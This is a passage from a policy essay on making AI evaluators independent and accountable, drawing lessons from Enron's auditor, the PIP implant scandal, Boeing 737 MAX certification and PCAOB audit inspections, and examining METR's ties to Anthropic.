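Arthur Andersen depended too much on Enron, whose accounts it audited. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that settled difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen already had an expert who saw the trouble, so hiring better experts would not have helped.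 An AI company could likewise get a critical examiner removed if it has a say in who examines it, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff.

TÜV Rheinland, a trusted German inspection company, made only shallow checks on the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP sold implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to several hundred thousand women. European law required a private body to approve PIP's quality system, and TÜV Rheinland did so. Its inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but always announced the visits, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. They never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records. France's medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

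The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. An AI audit could fail in the same way if the developer knew the audit date in advance and chose which documents the auditor saw. A customer who saw only the certificate would not know that the audit had failed.

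The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing had made a new flight-control system much more powerful without ensuring that key FAA staff understood the change. A single faulty sensor could make the system push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

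The FAA had a sensible reason to delegate to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft best. AI evaluators rely on developers for the same reason, as METR did when it used Anthropic's own test scores for unreleased models. An understaffed AI regulator might go further and accept a developer's tests instead of running its own.

Government bodies can also give way to political pressure, or keep outsiders from telling whether they have. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls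 the result a licensing system in practice.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, so the legal basis was national security. A very capable model could well justify such an order. A White House official said that the companies understand what the framework requires, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). But by early November the administration was refusing to release information on it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

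This case is less clear than the other three because nobody has shown that politics influenced the decision. But without published criteria, outsiders can't compare the government's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of other developers. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding what counts as a failure or who decides.

### The dispute over METR

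METR is the evaluator with the deepest access to Anthropic, so its independence matters. Gyges's September 2026 essay argues that METR is not a meaningful check on the company, relying partly on METR's own disclosures. METR wrote that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants would probably have to step aside if they had such ties to the people they were auditing, for instance if they had lived with or dated them.

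The essay also traces indirect financial links. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving had funded under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had financed. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

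Gyges's other two objections are simpler. METR is tiny beside Anthropic, which employs thousands of people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of METR's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job during METR's autumn assessment of the company. METR disclosed this but still answered "No" on the relevant checklist, which asks only whether staff work for the company at the same time. The checklist comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman points out that it also doesn't cover recent employment or consulting, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

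In METR's defense, a spokesperson repeated that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Curi also reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

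METR's conduct is better evidence of how independent it is from Anthropic than its ties are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. Two weeks later, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR publicly disagreed with it about the early warning threshold. METR would have been unlikely to do so then if it simply served Anthropic.

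But published disagreements can't show which questions METR's staff never thought to ask, or whether friendship led them to soften their wording. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which sets a fair test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything would trust the assessment materially less. METR shouldn't be the only one to apply that test. Gyges suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would be cheap and would answer much of the criticism.

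Part of the dispute is about what people expect of METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Anthropic later compared METR's team to bank examiners. On the evidence so far, METR is a skilled and fairly candid investigator, but Gyges is right that it lacks the powers this comparison implies.

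### A small profession with one outlook

Many evaluators share friends and donors, and several have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Critics fear that evaluators who are too close to the companies may understate the danger, while those who entered the field because they expected a catastrophe may overstate it. Kalkar and colleagues describe the risk as an ideological "monoculture" and note that forensic science had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions don't prevent bias.

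Extra checkers are much less useful when they think alike. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given fault only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose half of each evaluator's misses, or 10% of all serious faults, are of a type that none of them looks for. The chance that all three miss a fault rises to about 10%, and adding a fourth evaluator with the same training would barely reduce it.

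Hiring people with different training would do more. An audit of a medical chatbot needs doctors. Kalkar and colleagues would include disabled people in teams that test whether a system is accessible. For disputed questions such as loss of control, a sceptic and a worried researcher could agree before the test on what result would change their minds. Neither would have to give up their views, but both would find it harder to explain away a surprising result.

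### Licences, blind tests and conflict rules

In 2021 Deborah Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed a national board that would certify AI auditors, set their standards and oversee their work. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji conceded that the field had no professional code of conduct and no standard for a thorough audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar gap five years later, so a licence issued today can't certify much. They would start with what a licensing body can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and add requirements as methods improve.

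They would also limit each licence to a defined kind of work. An organisation that can evaluate AI tutors in classrooms may know nothing about hacking, and a general licence would let it sell audits in a field where it has no skill. Several specialists could work together on a large audit, with one responsible for the whole.

A written exam would show whether evaluators know the methods, but not whether they use them carefully in their everyday work. To check this, Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing test cases into that work without telling evaluators which cases are tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this since 2015. In the first three years, its analysts completed about 900 disguised test cases and recognised only 51 as tests.

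An AI version could use hidden failures, like those suggested earlier for setting evaluators' pay, or a specially altered model. If the licensing body planted ten faults over a year and required evaluators to find at least nine, an evaluator who normally finds 95% of faults would have a 91% chance of passing, and one who finds 70% a 15% chance. The hard part is making the planted faults convincing, especially to evaluators who work inside a company and can ask its staff. Developers would also have to cooperate without alerting anyone.

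Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to write. Anthropic already says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's guidance extends the equity rule to immediate family, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But financial ties to a rival matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not bar the arrangement on that ground. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but with a stricter rule readers would not have to wonder whether it does.

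Job offers need a separate rule. American accountants who are seeking work with an audit client must report it and leave the audit until the matter is settled. The same rule would have removed one METR evaluator from the Anthropic assessment, a significant loss for a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The rule still seems worthwhile, because disclosing a conflict informs readers but doesn't remove it.

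Checkers also shouldn't sell advice to the companies they check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design safety controls and then reviews them, and notes that the White House accord doesn't say how to handle such conflicts. Desai runs an assessment firm, so tougher standards might bring it business. A checker can also have a conflict if its own sales depend on the product it checks. Anthropic uses Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so a harsh report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

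Rotation limits how close a checker gets to one company. The partner who leads the audit of an American public company must be replaced after five years. In AI, rotating individuals is more practical than rotating organisations, because so few organisations can do the work. Five years would be far too long in AI, where a team can become friendly with the company it checks in a few months.

### Re-examining finished audits

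Conflict-of-interest rules don't prevent careless audits, so someone has to recheck some of the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body re-examine a random sample of audits, along with the most important ones and any that attract credible complaints. It would accept each audit, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it could not take new work and might lose its licence.

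In the earlier example, an auditor tempted to leave out a fault was better off reporting it only if the chance of being caught exceeded 16%. If a second team would spot the omission 80% of the time, the licensing body would have to re-examine more than one audit in five. That would be a huge task in accounting, but with a dozen deep reviews of AI companies a year, it would mean repeating about three.

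US financial auditing has the longest public record of such inspections. The PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms, reviews parts of several hundred audits a year and counts an audit as seriously deficient when the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence.

| Year of inspection | Inspected audits with a serious deficiency |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
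| 2024 | 39% |

These figures are high for a mature profession with exams, licences and a regulator. The four largest firms did better, but inspectors still found serious gaps in 26% of the audits they inspected at those firms in 2023 and 20% in 2024. There is little reason to expect AI auditing, a much younger profession, to do better without inspections.

An auditor can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so a 39% deficiency rate doesn't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. The PCAOB also deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, so its rates don't describe the average one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 audits are risky and half of those are deficient, while 10% of the other 900 are. The true rate is 14%. An inspector who examines 80 risky audits and 20 ordinary ones will report 42%. If she examines 50 of each the next year, her figure will fall to 30% even though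 no auditor has improved. An AI licensing body should therefore publish the results of its random sample separately.

Inspectors also have to keep secret what they plan to inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through staff the firm had hired from the board. They used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

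The PCAOB's position is insecure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, appoints its members and has been able to remove them at will since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a plan to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan was removed in the Senate. The board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's chair. By early 2026 the SEC had appointed a new chair and three other new members, and had approved a budget of $362 million, about 9% less than the year before. If deficiency rates fall under the new board, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the audits have improved or the inspectors have become more lenient.

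### Appeals and error records

Evaluators make mistakes, and a false alarm could cost a developer months of sales. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a company take a technical dispute to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. Unresolved disagreements would stay visible in the record.

If only companies can appeal evaluators' findings, the process will push evaluators towards leniency. Developers will challenge findings that are too harsh but have no reason to challenge ones that are too kind, so evaluators would learn that they can avoid hearings and paperwork by being lenient. Customers, employees and regulators should therefore be able to request a review of a favourable finding, with some way to screen out frivolous requests.

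A public record of each evaluator's errors would help buyers and regulators choose among evaluators. It might list every conclusion the evaluator later corrected and every incident that contradicted a favourable report. Raw totals would be unfair to evaluators who take on the most dangerous models, so the record should also show what each evaluator examined and how confident it was. Evaluators would hide fewer mistakes if correcting one promptly counted in their favour. American law gives accounting firms a similar incentive. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

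### Suing the auditor

The risk of being sued gives checkers another reason to be careful, but the draft Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. An IVO that forgot to run half its tests would therefore be protected. Under that rule, the women who sued TÜV Rheinland would probably have lost, because the Paris court found negligence, not deliberate wrongdoing.

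Evaluators have a serious case for some protection from liability. If an evaluator with $20 million in assets missed a fault that did $10 billion of harm, it would go bankrupt, and the victims could recover at most 0.2% of their losses from it. Few small evaluators would take that risk, and those that did might fill their reports with so many caveats that nobody could use them. Courts would also struggle to define negligence in a field that hasn't agreed on what a competent audit involves.

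A cap on liability would deal with most of this better than immunity does. Germany limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million but sets no limit for gross negligence. An AI law could set the cap at an amount that insurers are willing to cover. That would also give an insurer an interest in the evaluator's methods.

The law should also distinguish between the people who might sue. A developer could sue to punish an honest but unfavourable report, and evaluators need strong protection against such suits. They need less protection from people harmed by a careless favourable report. The draft's shield would apply equally to both kinds of suit.

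### Who checks the last checker

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on AI-driven research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic, which METR had checked, was therefore also deciding who could use the full report to check METR's work. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

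Adding another layer of oversight doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that layer. In American auditing, accounting firms check companies, the PCAOB checks the firms, the SEC checks the PCAOB, Congress checks the SEC and voters check Congress. Each layer knows less about the original accounts than the one below it, and very few voters have an opinion about audit evidence. A change in attitude near the top can also disrupt all the layers below, as happened to the PCAOB in 2025.

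A more promising answer is to have several bodies with different funders and powers check one another, so that none goes unchecked. If a government institute bends to politicians, a nonprofit funded by donations can say so. If the nonprofit is too friendly with a developer, an insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to check again. Journalists and academics can criticise all three, and a court can make any of them produce documents.

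Aviation shows how one country's regulator can act as a check on another's. After the second 737 MAX crash, on March 10, 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on March 11 and European regulators did so on March 12. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, didn't ground it until March 13. The foreign regulators did not answer to the FAA or Boeing, and they had their own passengers to protect. The British institute could play a similar role when an American body has approved an AI model, provided the developer couldn't punish the institute by withdrawing access.

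Checking bodies can check each other only if they can see each other's evidence. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous outsider, could recalculate METR's time horizons because METR had published enough information. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If the public can't see that evidence, at least one body that neither METR nor Anthropic chose should have the right to see it, under the same security rules as METR.

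Adding a second team to each of the twelve reviews in the earlier funding example would cost another $3.2 million a year, and the developer's engineers would have to answer many of the same questions twice. Sharing raw records would save time, but if the two teams also share the same tests, they will repeat each other's mistakes.

Checkers can also become lazier when there are several of them. Suppose that one evaluator would catch 80% of faults. If three evaluators each do half as much work because they assume the others are looking, each might catch only 40%. Together they would catch about 78%, slightly fewer than the single evaluator, with one and a half times the effort. Each could then say that another evaluator should have found the faults they missed. Anthropic and Irregular had a milder version of this problem when neither noticed that the test models could reach the internet.

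The law can reduce this by making one named body responsible for each important question, such as whether a developer's monitors cover all its internal tests. Other bodies could still investigate the same question and publish a different answer, but the named body could not use them as an excuse for missing a fault.
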